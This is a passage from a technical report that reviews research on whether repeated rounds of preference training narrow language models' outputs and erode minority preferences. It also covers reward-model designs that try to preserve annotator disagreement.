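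The evidence for compounding is weaker. In every setting with model-written text, the gap grew by about three or four points in the first iteration. Over the next four iterations, it grew by another 3.5 points in one setting, 2.5 in another and 0.4 in a third, and shrank by 2.9 in the fourth. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that continuing from the latest model makes the problem worse than restarting does. The second and third rows fit this conclusion, but the last two rows show the opposite.

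The gap in the fourth row may have narrowed because the model got worse for everyone, so that isn't necessarily an improvement. By the end, the model's score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge had dropped to 25%, about what guessing would give, and it was also worse at recognising professions.

The most striking change was for nurses. In the second row's setting, the model began by recognising male nurses 9 percentage points less often than female nurses and ended at 43 points less often, with most of the change in the last three iterations. This pattern fits a compounding loss for an unusual group. But the gap moved erratically for some other professions. For fashion models, it favoured men by 7 points at the start, women by 21 after the fourth iteration, and men by 24 after the fifth. With swings this large, the steady trend for nurses could be partly chance. Nobody chose between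 responses in this experiment either, so it is closer to model collapse than to the erosion of a preference.

### When the feedback always favours the newer model

Roe and colleagues got a very different result with their third method, DPO cycles, which they tested on four of the traits. When each cycle started from the previous cycle's model, superstitious optimism and bliss grew strongly, cynicism grew moderately, and reckless advice barely grew. In the main experiment on superstitious optimism, the trait grew in every run with at least 80 comparisons per cycle, at values of β from 0.025 to 0.4. The early models scored almost the same as the original, so a very small initial difference was enough to start the growth. Restarting each cycle from the original model mostly prevented growth.

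When the researchers continued document training from one model to the next, they found no significant amplification, so carrying the weights forward isn't sufficient. The DPO runs that restarted still took their preferred responses from the latest model, so passing on its outputs wasn't sufficient either. Amplification seems to require both feedback that consistently favors the same direction and a model that retains what it learned in the previous round.

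The experiment can't show whether the starting weights or the reference model matters more, because each cycle used its starting model as the reference. A run that continued from the latest weights but kept the original reference would separate their effects. The calculations in "What carries over from one round to the next" predict that a minority preference would still erode in such a run, but that the erosion would eventually stop.

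The researchers used simulated users instead of annotators. These users always preferred the newer model's responses, which amounts to a 100 to 0 vote for whatever the last cycle added. People with fixed tastes wouldn't vote this way. Someone who enjoys a little optimism may still reject an answer with too much of it, and Roe and colleagues acknowledge that users might stop preferring a trait once it becomes extreme. The result shows that consistent pressure compounds under continued DPO, but not that a 95 to 5 split among annotators produces such pressure.

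It also shows that repetition doesn't inherently favour common responses. Superstitious optimism was rare in the original model's answers but spread because the feedback rewarded it. Repetition would also help a minority whose favourite response kept winning comparisons.

Ordinary measures of variety would not have revealed the spread of superstition. The researchers estimated how many plausible next words the model was choosing between, and this number rose at first as the model expressed superstition in more ways. The number fell sharply only in three runs with weak penalties, where the text also stopped making sense. Other runs stayed mostly coherent, although sentences could become very short by the fourth cycle.

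### Variety over rounds of training on correct answers

Researchers have studied repeated DPO most closely in mathematics, where a program can replace the annotators. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of fixed and moving reference models in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*. They trained a Gemma model for three rounds to solve problems with a code interpreter. It began with 77.5% accuracy on GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems, and 46.1% on MATH, a harder set. Accuracy rose to 79.9% and 48.0% with the original model as a fixed reference, and to 83.9% and 51.2% with a reference updated every round.

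Xiong and colleagues report that updating the reference made the solutions less varied, but they don't give a measurement of variety for either method. Over the three rounds with an updated reference, the share of sampled solutions that were correct rose from 47% to 76%, so some of the lost variety must have come from fewer mistakes.

Their other results suggest that losing variety can hurt developers themselves. A β of 0.01 gave the largest improvement in the first round, but a β of 0.1 gave better results after three rounds. The researchers suspect that the weaker penalty removed variety that later rounds needed. Taking a third of the samples from the previous round's model, instead of all of them from the latest, raised the final MATH score from 49.5% to 51.2%.

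In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) measured variety after each of six rounds of DPO on Mistral-7B. Each round paired correct solutions with incorrect ones and updated the reference model. Under the standard procedure, variety fell throughout, and it fell further when the model wrote 50 solutions per question than when it wrote 10. This resembles the result for curation with a single reward, where a larger pool speeds up the collapse, but the extra loss may come from extra training, because more samples also give more questions with both a correct and an incorrect solution to compare.

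The researchers tried two remedies: keeping the responses from all earlier rounds, and selecting responses that differ from each other. These are the results with 50 samples per question. Variety is the average difference in meaning between correct solutions, so a higher number means more variety.

| Procedure | Variety on GSM8K | Accuracy on GSM8K | Variety on MATH | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
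| Standard | 0.106 | 71.8% | 0.228 | 18.6% |
| Keep earlier responses | 0.118 | 71.6% | 0.247 | 19.0% |
| Select varied responses | 0.145 | 71.6% | 0.264 | 18.8% |
| Both | 0.152 | 72.2% | 0.273 | 19.4% |

Each row shows the method's best round out of six, so different rows may come from different rounds. Still, in the charts for all six rounds, the two remedies together maintained or increased variety with almost no loss of accuracy, while the standard procedure reduced variety. Repeating DPO therefore need not cause a continuing loss of variety.

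Keeping earlier responses was the less reliable remedy, and it slightly reduced variety on MATH with 10 samples per question. This matters for pipelines like Meta's, which keep old comparisons for the reward model but may not select them for variety.

The selection method might not help people with unusual tastes. Before choosing varied responses, it discards any that are far from the rest in meaning, since these are often poor solutions. If a developer applied the same filter to advice about a business plan, it could remove a single blunt verdict that appeared alongside 50 encouraging ones.

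In both mathematics experiments, a model's chance of getting at least one correct answer in many attempts at a problem changed little over the rounds. The models could evidently still produce rare correct solutions. But this training rewards correct solutions, whereas a minority's favourite answer usually loses the comparison. The experiments don't show whether rare responses survive when training repeatedly penalises them.

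### Losses and recovery across different stages

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines output variety in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released the intermediate versions. The researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. They compared two lines of seven-billion-parameter models: Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

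| Line | Original model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |

Each percentage is the share of the original model's variety that remained. The stages use different methods rather than repeating one, so the table can't show whether repetition compounds the losses or slows them. Think lost 62 points in its first stage and only four in its second, which shows that the largest loss can come before any preference training. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the early loss to Think's narrow training data, which consisted of reasoning by two other models.

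The line of models in the Instruct row started from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning, not from the original model, so variety was already down to 38%. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, on data from more varied sources, raised it to 62%. Across tasks, the median recovery was 40% of the lost variety. DPO then removed most of this gain.

This recovery is relevant to the erosion argument's fourth premise, that nothing restores what was lost. A later stage of training with broader data can restore some variety. But the two datasets also differed in other ways, such as whether they included reasoning, so breadth may not be the only cause. The restored variety also may not include the answers that a minority preferred.

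The variety of Think's responses fell especially far, by 78%, on prompts from PRISM, the dataset of conversations with participants from many countries. Many of these prompts deal with values and contested topics, but the drop doesn't show that minority opinions disappeared, because the researchers used only the prompts and didn't check which participants would have liked the responses. Think's responses still often logically contradicted each other, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was expressing different opinions or just being inconsistent. Instruct's responses contradicted each other less, which is better evidence that opposing positions had become rarer.

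Some narrowing is also desirable, because part of the lost variety on tasks with right answers came from the models making fewer mistakes. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of short programming problems and 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions.

### What users write after a new model arrives

Outside the laboratory, the feedback loop also includes people, who may change their minds after talking to a model. Qiu, He and colleagues (*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, 2025) looked for signs of this in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They counted diversity as low if two randomly chosen concepts tended to be close together in the tree. Their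 main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

The researchers reasoned that if each new version learns from users whom earlier versions have influenced, introducing it should speed up the loss of diversity. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version switches they could study. They then compared each person's messages before and after the switches among the most active 1% of users, adjusting for factors such as language and time. All six estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant, and the one for the main measure was not.

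The trends over the whole period were also mixed. The diversity of value-related concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5.

Qiu and colleagues call these results early-stage evidence, which seems right. They didn't observe any training, and a new version can differ from the old one not only in its data but also in its abilities and style, which might change what users ask about. With only three switches between versions, unrelated events could also affect the results. Even a clear effect would show a change in the topics people write about, not in which answers they prefer.

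The paper's mathematical model explains how such a loop could mislead everyone. One AI system and $N-1$ people try to estimate the same quantity. The system gives each person's estimate a weight of $\lambda_1$ and each person gives the system's estimate a weight of $\lambda_2$, where 1 means trusting it as much as their own. People don't realise that the system's estimate already includes theirs, so they count the same evidence twice. If

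$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

the double counting grows from step to step, and the group fails to settle on the true value however much evidence it collects. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

The researchers also simulated 100 people with a small language model and had them repeatedly consult a supposed authority, which drew its opinions from theirs. The authority's underlying model received no training, and the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust it. On all four contested topics, the group ended up near one extreme. When asked whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have stepped down earlier, the group began in two camps and ended in one. One camp disappeared because its members changed their minds, so the minority's share of the people, $q$, fell. In erosion, the minority's share of the model's output falls while $q$ stays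 the same.

### How strong the evidence is

A short search for an experiment that retrained a language model for at least three rounds on the judgments of real, divided annotators found none. The nearest studies each lack something important:

| Study | What was repeated | Source of the preferences | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues | Imitation or DPO | Simulated users who favour the newer model | Strength of a trait |
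| Qin and colleagues | Six rounds of DPO | Correct answers | Variety of solutions |
| Xiong and colleagues | Three rounds of DPO | Correct answers | Accuracy |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Five iterations of imitation | None | Gap between men and women |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Nothing; the stages differ | Included AI judgments and checkable answers | Variety of responses |
| Qiu and colleagues | Three version switches | Unknown | Variety of users' messages |

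There is fairly strong evidence that a single round can reduce a minority's share. Some of the loss happens before training, when developers merge the annotators' labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes models that learned rules from the safety labels of different demographic groups. Most groups had rules that picked out material they considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. The paper suggests adding these rules to the majority's model. That would protect cautious minorities but not permissive ones, because the rules can only make the model stricter. Chua and colleagues point out that once a majority vote discards an acceptable answer, later optimisation can't take it into account.

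The best evidence from training itself is the experiment by Liu, Xu and colleagues on partisan survey answers, in which every training sequence exaggerated the imbalance between two groups. But the data did not come from people judging the model's responses, and the smallest minorities in the training data made up 10% of it. A minority can also gain in a single round if its favourite is an acceptable compromise.

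The evidence for compounding in general is moderate and depends on the setting. Continued DPO made traits grow over several cycles, and standard DPO reduced the variety of solutions over six rounds. Imitation mostly didn't strengthen traits, and restarting mostly prevented growth. Neither of Roe and colleagues' DPO setups exactly matches Meta's published pipelines, which appear to restart the weights but pass on selected responses, so the results don't show whether or how fast losses would build up in such a pipeline.

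The evidence that repeated training compounds losses for minority preferences is weak and indirect. The closest result comes from the CIFAR-10 image experiments, where a class favoured in up to 30% of selections almost vanished, but automatic scorers rather than people made those selections. For language models, the case rests mainly on combining the one-round results with the mathematics of repetition. None of the language-model experiments measured the share of outputs that reflected minority preferences, so the lack of direct evidence doesn't show that those preferences are safe.

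Measuring that share would be fairly cheap. With standard statistical thresholds, about 6,700 independent responses per round would usually be enough to detect a fall from 5% to 4%, and about 900 would be enough to detect a fall from 5% to 2.5%, provided that the researchers could reliably recognise the responses the minority prefers. Annotators would cost more. Community Alignment, the dataset by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, shows that recruiting a suitable group is possible. Its annotators followed instructions to rely on their own opinions instead of a common rubric, and the median annotator completed 26 conversations. But the researchers collected these judgments only once, not over successive rounds.

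## Reward models that keep disagreement

If 80% of annotators like an encouraging answer and 20% dislike it, an ordinary reward model reduces their judgments to one score, which can't show that anyone objected. Researchers have tried to preserve the disagreement by predicting a spread of scores for each response, training a set of reward models that disagree as often as the annotators do, or learning a separate reward model for each group or person. But a policy trained on these reward models can still drop the answers the minority prefers.

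### A spread of scores for each response

A distributional reward model predicts a spread of scores for a response instead of one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues built two versions, which they call distributional preference learning. The mean-and-variance version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and treats the score as a random draw from a bell curve. The chance of one response beating another is then

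$$P(y \text{ beats } y')=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{\sigma(y)^2+\sigma(y')^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Training adjusts the means and the spreads together to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The categorical version starts from a fixed ladder of possible scores and predicts a probability for each rung, so it can represent two peaks where a bell curve has only one. In both versions the spread stands for disagreement, not for a shortage of data, and it doesn't shrink to zero as comparisons accumulate.

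To measure hidden disagreement in a whole dataset, they calculate

$$r^2=\frac{\text{variance of the means}}{\text{variance of the means}+\text{average of the variances}}$$

A value near 1 means that the responses explain almost all the variation in scores. In the test dataset, annotators were asked to pick the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The mean-and-variance model reached 0.89 on the helpfulness half and 0.77 on the harmlessness half, but only 0.53 on the two combined, even though its input didn't show which question the annotators had answered. The categorical model's values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The hidden conflict shows up as a drop within each model and can't be read from the absolute value, since the mean-and-variance model scored 0.53 on the combined data and the categorical model scored the same on the harmlessness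 half alone, where the instruction was consistent.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues changed the training and tried a harder task on MultiPref and HelpSteer2: identifying the individual pairs on which real annotators strongly disagreed. Their mean-and-variance model learns from every annotator's verdict, including ties and the difference between slight and significant preferences, and accounts for people's tendency to judge similar responses alike. Their categorical model predicts the distribution of annotators' 1-to-5 ratings. The detection score in the table is the probability that a model ranks a divided pair as more divided than an agreed one, so guessing gives 0.50.

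| Reward model | MultiPref: agreement with annotators | MultiPref: detection | HelpSteer2: agreement with annotators | HelpSteer2: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, trained on every vote | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Original mean-and-variance model | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| New mean-and-variance model | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| New categorical model | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

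The new models detect some disagreement with little or no loss of accuracy, but even the best of them gets the order wrong about a third of the time. For minorities, the detector's performance matters less than how developers use it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest removing divided pairs or treating them specially. Removing them from training would discard minority votes, but removing them from benchmarks is easier to defend. Of the 50 prompts in the WildBench benchmark that their model rated most divisive, 21 had one response that complied and another that refused, and the benchmark's automatic judge favoured the complying response every time.

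### Two camps or one noisy population

Suppose 80% of people score an encouraging answer +1 and the other 20% score it −1. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64. Now suppose everyone has the same taste, but each person's scores vary from one occasion to the next and are normally distributed with the same mean and variance. A mean-and-variance model stores the same two numbers for both populations. In the second population, about 23% of scores still fall below zero, though nobody consistently objects to the answer.

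A categorical model can show the two peaks, but it doesn't record which people belong to each. Suppose the encouraging answer scores +1 from 80% of people and −1 from 20%, and the blunt answer scores the reverse. If these are two firm camps, the encouraging answer wins 80% of comparisons. If each person's two scores are instead unrelated, 64% of people score the encouraging answer higher, 4% score the blunt one higher, and 32% score them equally. When that 32% choose at random, the encouraging answer still wins 80%. The votes are therefore the same whether 20% or 4% of people prefer the blunt answer, but retesting the annotators would distinguish the two cases.

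*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026), a related method, lets the strength of preference in DPO vary from one comparison to the next. On PRISM, this raised the average margin across demographic subgroups without lowering the overall margin much. But the strength is always positive, so the model can represent differences in how much people care about a ranking, but not people who hold the opposite one. It would treat the 20% as members of the majority who chose wrongly.

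### What comparisons leave undetermined

The spread has a further problem. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons alone, however many there are, can't determine the means and standard deviations. Adding the same constant to every mean leaves every predicted choice unchanged, and so does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. For example, two responses with means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 give the first a 76% chance of winning, and so do means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10.

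This defect is mild on its own, because rescaling everything at once doesn't change r² or which response has the widest spread. It is more serious with the comparisons developers collect, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. In principle the scale could differ from prompt to prompt, which would make spreads on different prompts hard to compare. With only two responses, we can't even tell from the votes which one is divisive, since the same 76% fits standard deviations of 1 and 1, of 1.41 and 0, or of 0 and 1.41. A prompt needs four responses before the number of win rates, six, matches the number of unknowns. (These extensions of the proof are this report's own.) In practice the network fills the gap with patterns from other prompts, which may or may not be right.

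Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They proved that a class covering most practical learning methods can't use anonymous comparisons to reliably estimate how much rewards vary between types of people. A useful approximate correction is possible if each judgment comes with a second one by the same person.

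Fang and colleagues repair the model with coarse grades. Each response gets two extra labels, which state whether it clears a low bar $b_1$ and a high bar $b_2$. This amounts to grading it bad, normal or good. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the shares of judgments that clear each bar, then

$$\sigma=\frac{b_2-b_1}{\Phi^{-1}(c_1)-\Phi^{-1}(c_2)},\qquad \mu=b_1+\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(c_1)$$

so the grades determine both numbers. With bars at −0.5 and 0.5, the united but noisy population clears the low bar 91.5% of the time and the high bar 55% of the time, and the formulas return a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The two camps would give themselves away. They clear both bars 80% of the time, no grades fall in between, and the formula for σ divides by zero, a sign that a bell curve is the wrong shape.

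That would require several people to grade each response. In the experiments, each response instead received one fixed grade, either from another reward model or from a DeepSeek model acting as judge. Such grades tie the scores to the judge's standard of quality and contain no information about how people disagree. They did improve accuracy. Three-billion-parameter models trained on MultiPref scored 71.7% on the benchmark RewardBench with a single score, 73.2% with a spread, and between 78% and 82% with a spread and grades. But the models without grades were trained without the judge's assessments, so some of the gain may come from those assessments rather than from a better estimate of disagreement.

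### Scores with several peaks

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that scores follow a distribution of a particular shape. Its reward model turns random noise into a score in small steps, the way image generators turn noise into a picture. A language model's representation of the prompt and response guides the steps. The model repeats this 32 times from different noise, and the resulting scores form a distribution that can have any number of peaks.

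The researchers compared these spreads with the individual ratings in HelpSteer2. For helpfulness, the predicted spreads were closer to the real ones than a single average spread applied to every response, by all three measures of distance they used. For correctness, they were closer by one measure and slightly further away by the other two. Several peaks also appeared more often where people disagreed:

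| Annotators' helpfulness ratings | Share of responses with several predicted peaks |
|---|---|
| Within one point of each other | 37.6% |
| At least two points apart | 55.5% |
| Some low and some high | 63.2% |

The trend is in the right direction, but the model predicts several peaks for more than a third of the responses on which people broadly agree, and fails to do so for more than a third of the most polarised ones. A second peak is therefore only weak evidence of a second camp. Like the categorical model, a diffusion model also doesn't record whether the people who form the low peak on one response are the same people who form the high peak on another.

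### A set of reward models that matches the population

A set of complete reward models can keep such connections, because each member ranks every response. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) gives the members weights that sum to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the members that score $y$ above $y'$ equals the share of annotators who prefer $y$. If 5% of annotators prefer the blunt answer, members with 5% of the weight must score it higher. The calibration error is the average squared gap between the members' weight and the annotators' share.

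One reward model per annotator would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody observes annotators' complete rankings. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues proved that, unless P equals NP, no algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set of reward models in time polynomial in the number of responses, even for a single prompt with exactly known vote shares. The difficulty is that some combinations of vote shares can't come from any population of people with consistent rankings. For example, the shares who prefer red to blue, blue to green and green to red can't all be 80%, because a consistent ranking satisfies at most two of these preferences and the shares can therefore total at most 200%. A fast method for finding perfectly calibrated sets would also determine which combinations are possible, and that problem is known to be hard.

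An approximate set is much easier, since on the order of 1/ε members are enough to reduce the error to ε. The researchers trained eight members one after another from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, each on the errors left by the earlier ones. On all four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two to four members achieved a lower error than any single reward model whose vote goes entirely to the majority's choice. Improvements tapered off at around six members. The members also ranked responses differently from each other. The comparison slightly favors the method, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts probabilities and could also match many of the splits, though it can't supply several rankings for training several policies.

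The error measure does little to protect rare preferences. On a pair that splits 95 to 5, a set of reward models that ignores the minority has an error of only 0.05², or 0.0025. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove outliers, the models that disagree with the population far more than necessary, and keep the set nearly calibrated. They intend this as a safeguard against extreme views. But if a 5% minority opposed the majority on every question, its reward model would disagree with a random annotator 95% of the time, against 5% for the majority's, and would be among the first removed. A reward model that shared most people's judgments and differed only on bluntness might be kept.

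Matching the split on every pair also doesn't determine which answer people like best. For example, half of one population might rank answers gushing, balanced, blunt, from best to worst, while the other half ranks them in reverse. In another population, half might rank them balanced, gushing, blunt, and half blunt, gushing, balanced. Every pair splits 50 to 50 in both, yet balanced answers are nobody's favourite in the first population and half the people's favourite in the second. One calibrated set could therefore lead to policies that never give a balanced answer, and another to policies that give balanced answers half the time. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't resolve this and that developers would need to ask people for rankings or for their favourites from larger sets of answers.

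### Separate reward models for groups

If developers know which judgments came from the same person, they can look for groups. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, begin with what they call an impossibility result for training on a single reward. They compare the resulting policy with the one that would suit a given group best, and measure both by that group's own objective, including the penalty for leaving the reference model. For a group with a share $q$ of the judgments, the shortfall is at least

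$$C\,\frac{d\,(1-q)}{\beta^2}$$

where $d$ measures how distinctive the group's choices are and $C$ depends on the reward features and the policy. The shortfall grows as the group gets smaller or more unusual and as the penalty gets weaker. The dependence on size is gentle, though. The factor $1-q$ is 0.95 for a group of 5% and still 0.5 for a group of half. And some shortfall is inevitable for any policy that several groups with opposed favourites have to share, whatever rewards it trained on.

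Their algorithm has two parts:

1. Sort the annotators. Start with a chosen number of reward models, assign each annotator to the one that best predicts all of that person's choices, retrain each model on its own annotators, and repeat until the assignments settle.
2. Train the policy for whoever is worst off. At each step, work out the average reward of every group under the current policy, and improve the policy for the group with the lowest.

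GPT-4 played the annotators in the larger tests. It followed instructions to prefer different styles, and after four iterations the algorithm had sorted all the simulated users correctly. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model predicted 71.6% of the larger group's choices and 42.0% of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing. The researchers then trained policies on three pairs of groups and had GPT-4 compare the answers with those of the original model. Each cell gives the win rate by the first group's preferences and then by the second's:

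| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |
| MaxMin | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

The gap between the last two rows is large for the second group, but the MaxMin runs appear to have used equal groups. The gains over the first row are 1 to 8 points on 50 prompts, and some may be due to chance. The tests therefore don't show that the sorting step would find a group that makes up one in eleven people, let alone one in twenty. If the developer allows for two groups and the population has three, the sorting step has to combine the smallest with one of the others.

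Serving the worst-off group also differs from giving each group its share. If the majority values encouraging answers at 1 and blunt ones at 0, and a 5% minority has the opposite values, the best policy under this rule gives blunt answers half the time. If both groups also value a balanced answer at 0.6, the best policy always gives that answer.

Shirali and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which is that comparisons determine a group's rewards only up to an added constant. Adding 10 to every score in the minority's reward model changes none of its predicted choices, but it makes the minority look extremely well off, so an algorithm that favours the worst-off group would train for the majority alone. They proved that, under weak conditions, weighted sums are the only ways of combining groups' rewards that don't depend on such arbitrary choices. The plain average is the natural candidate.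 A developer who wants to favour the worst off must therefore decide how to put different groups' rewards on a common scale, because the comparisons don't determine one.

### Separate reward models for individuals

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that does not require choosing a number of groups. One network converts a few of a person's past choices into a short list of numbers that describes their taste. The reward model takes this list as an extra input, so it can score the same answer high for one person and low for another. The first network outputs a range of plausible lists rather than a single list, so the system can also pick the questions whose answers would narrow the range most. In simulated robot tasks, picking questions this way achieved the same results with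 half as many questions.

The researchers tested the reward models on constructed users. In the main language test, one user always chose the more helpful of two responses and another always chose the more honest, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which they disagreed. A seven-billion-parameter Llama model correctly predicted 47% of choices with a single score, 50% with distributional preference learning and 76% with the personal description. With four kinds of user, a smaller model correctly predicted 53%, 53% and 61%. Because the researchers removed the pairs on which users agreed, a model without information about the person was bound to do badly. The test therefore shows that a few choices can reveal someone's type, but it doesn't measure how much personalisation would help with ordinary prompts.

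A rare taste takes more evidence to recognise than a common one. Suppose 5% of users prefer blunt answers and choose them 90% of the time, while the rest choose them 10% of the time. After one blunt choice, the chance that a new user belongs to the 5% is 32%, and after two it is 81%, so a couple of questions can be enough if they are about bluntness. A user who has answered none gets a description drawn from the general population.

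Poddar and colleagues also found that raw scores had very different scales for different users. They replaced each score with the average chance that the user would prefer that response to another, which amounts to a Borda count with a single voter.

DPO skips the reward model but doesn't easily avoid this bookkeeping. Shirali and colleagues considered a developer who has the judgment of every type of user on every pair of responses. They proved that a loss function can lead to the policy with the best average reward if it uses only the pairs on which all types agree, but that no loss function can do so while using the other pairs. They conclude that using all the data requires training individual reward models first.

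The designs ask for increasingly detailed information about annotators:

| Design | What the developer must have |
|---|---|
| Spread of scores | Anonymous votes, plus grades to fix the scale. Several people's grades per response would be needed to reveal camps. |
| Pairwise calibrated set | The share of votes on each pair, so several annotators per pair, but no identities |
| MaxMin-RLHF | A record of which judgments came from the same person, and the number of groups |
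| Variational preference learning | Several judgments from each annotator, and a few from every new user |

### From stored disagreement to a policy

The simplest way to train a policy on a spread of scores is to take the mean, and Wang and colleagues do this by default. In the earlier example of the two camps, an encouraging answer has a mean of 0.6 and a blunt one a mean of −0.6. With a β of 0.1 and a reference model that gives both equally often, the odds formula leaves blunt answers with 0.0006% of the output. The reward model's scores reflect the fifth of people who want blunt answers, but the policy almost never gives one. Wang and colleagues did find that training on their averaged scores produced a better policy than training on either of two single-score models, with 74.8% against 73.6% and 71.5% on a conversation test called MT-Bench. But that test measures general quality, and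 the policy could stop giving the answers a minority prefers without its result changing.

Another option is to subtract a penalty for disagreement from each answer's mean score. Wang and colleagues used a penalty of 0.4 standard deviations to choose among candidate answers. With that penalty, the encouraging answer falls from 0.6 to 0.28, and blunt answers stay last at −0.92. A balanced answer that everybody scores at 0.3 loses nothing and wins, although its mean is only half the encouraging answer's. The penalty favours answers that nobody minds, much as the Borda count can.

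Siththaranjan and colleagues used a stronger version for safety, scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted spread. Standard training on the mixture of helpful and harmless judgments produced a reward model that favoured the harmful response to 25% of jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to trick a model into misbehaving). Using the bottom 1% of the categorical spread cut this to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. A rule like this gives any group above 1% something close to a veto. People who object to bomb-making instructions can block them, and the 5% who dislike gushing praise could block that too. But the 5% can't use their veto to get a blunt answer, because the other 95% can block it.

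Choosing a reward model at random sounds as if it should preserve every position, and whether it does depends on where the choice happens:

- **At each small training step.** The steps add up to training on the average reward. If four steps in five push towards encouragement and one pushes back equally hard, the policy ends up encouraging.
- **At each request.** The developer trains a separate policy for every reward model and picks one according to the weights whenever a prompt arrives. With the two camps, a fifth of answers are blunt.
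- **At each selection.** A randomly chosen reward model picks each winner for the next model to imitate. This is the group model of curation, in which both kinds of answer can survive.

The last two work because they mix answers. The first adds scores, so the larger side can cancel the smaller one, and the exponent 1/β then enlarges whatever lead remains.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues propose choosing a policy at each request. They also suggest showing the user several policies' answers side by side, or selecting the policy that fits the user's stated preference. Instead of training the policies, they generated 100 responses to each of 50 prompts and ranked them with each reward model. Poddar and colleagues trained policies that adapt to a person, but only for simulated robots. Using stored disagreement to build a language model that gives a minority its share of answers therefore remains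 mostly untested, even for a single round.

### What repetition would do to these designs

None of the experiments described here ran a second round, in which people would judge the trained policy's responses and the developer would fit a new reward model to their judgments. One likely weakness over repeated rounds is that a minority's answers appear in fewer comparisons as they become rarer.

Suppose the first policy trains on the mean and gives blunt answers 0.0006% of the time. In the second round, only about one in 80,000 random pairs would contain both a blunt and an encouraging answer. A new distributional model would have almost no evidence that people disagree about bluntness, so it might predict a narrow spread. If the first policy instead gave blunt answers 20% of the time, 32% of pairs would contain both kinds, and the second reward model could learn the disagreement again.

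Pairwise calibration has the same weakness because it averages the error over pairs that a base model produces. Ignoring a 20% minority adds 0.013 to the error when a fifth of outputs are blunt, but only 0.0008 when one in a hundred is. If the developer recalculates the error on each new model's outputs, measured calibration could therefore improve even as the minority's answers disappear. Measuring the error on a fixed set of old pairs in every round would prevent this.

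## Whether fairness in every round protects minorities in the long run

A developer can check one round of training for fairness much more easily than a long series of rounds, but fairness in every round does not always protect minorities in the long run. A minority can still disappear through bad luck in sampling or because its members stop using the product. A minority can also keep its share over time even if most single decisions go entirely against it.

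### Three kinds of per-round fairness

Per-round fairness is a condition on how groups are treated within one round. It can mean at least three things:

- Equal weight: every judgment counts the same in training.
- Proportional output: a group that makes up a share $q$ of the people gets responses that suit it a share $q$ of the time.
- Best treatment of the worst-off: no other policy would serve the worst-served group better.

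Long-run preservation means that a minority's output share stays above some positive level however many rounds the developer runs.

Giving every vote equal weight in each round doesn't guarantee that minorities are protected in the long run. In the earlier example with a moving reference model and a β of 1, a 40% minority fell to 12% of the output after five rounds even though every vote counted the same. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, found a related problem in a method that averages models of individual people's preferences. With two groups, the minority wins less than its proportional share of the disputes, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more.

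Proportional output looks much safer, because a 5% minority that gets 5% of the output in every round keeps its share. But a developer aiming for proportional output can miss the target by chance, and the target changes if people leave.

### Losing a minority by chance

As in basic model collapse, suppose each new model copies $N$ responses sampled from the previous one, with no selection among them. If 5% of the old model's responses are blunt, the expected share in the sample is also 5%. Each round is therefore fair on average, but a particular sample might contain 4% or 7%, and the next model starts from that share.

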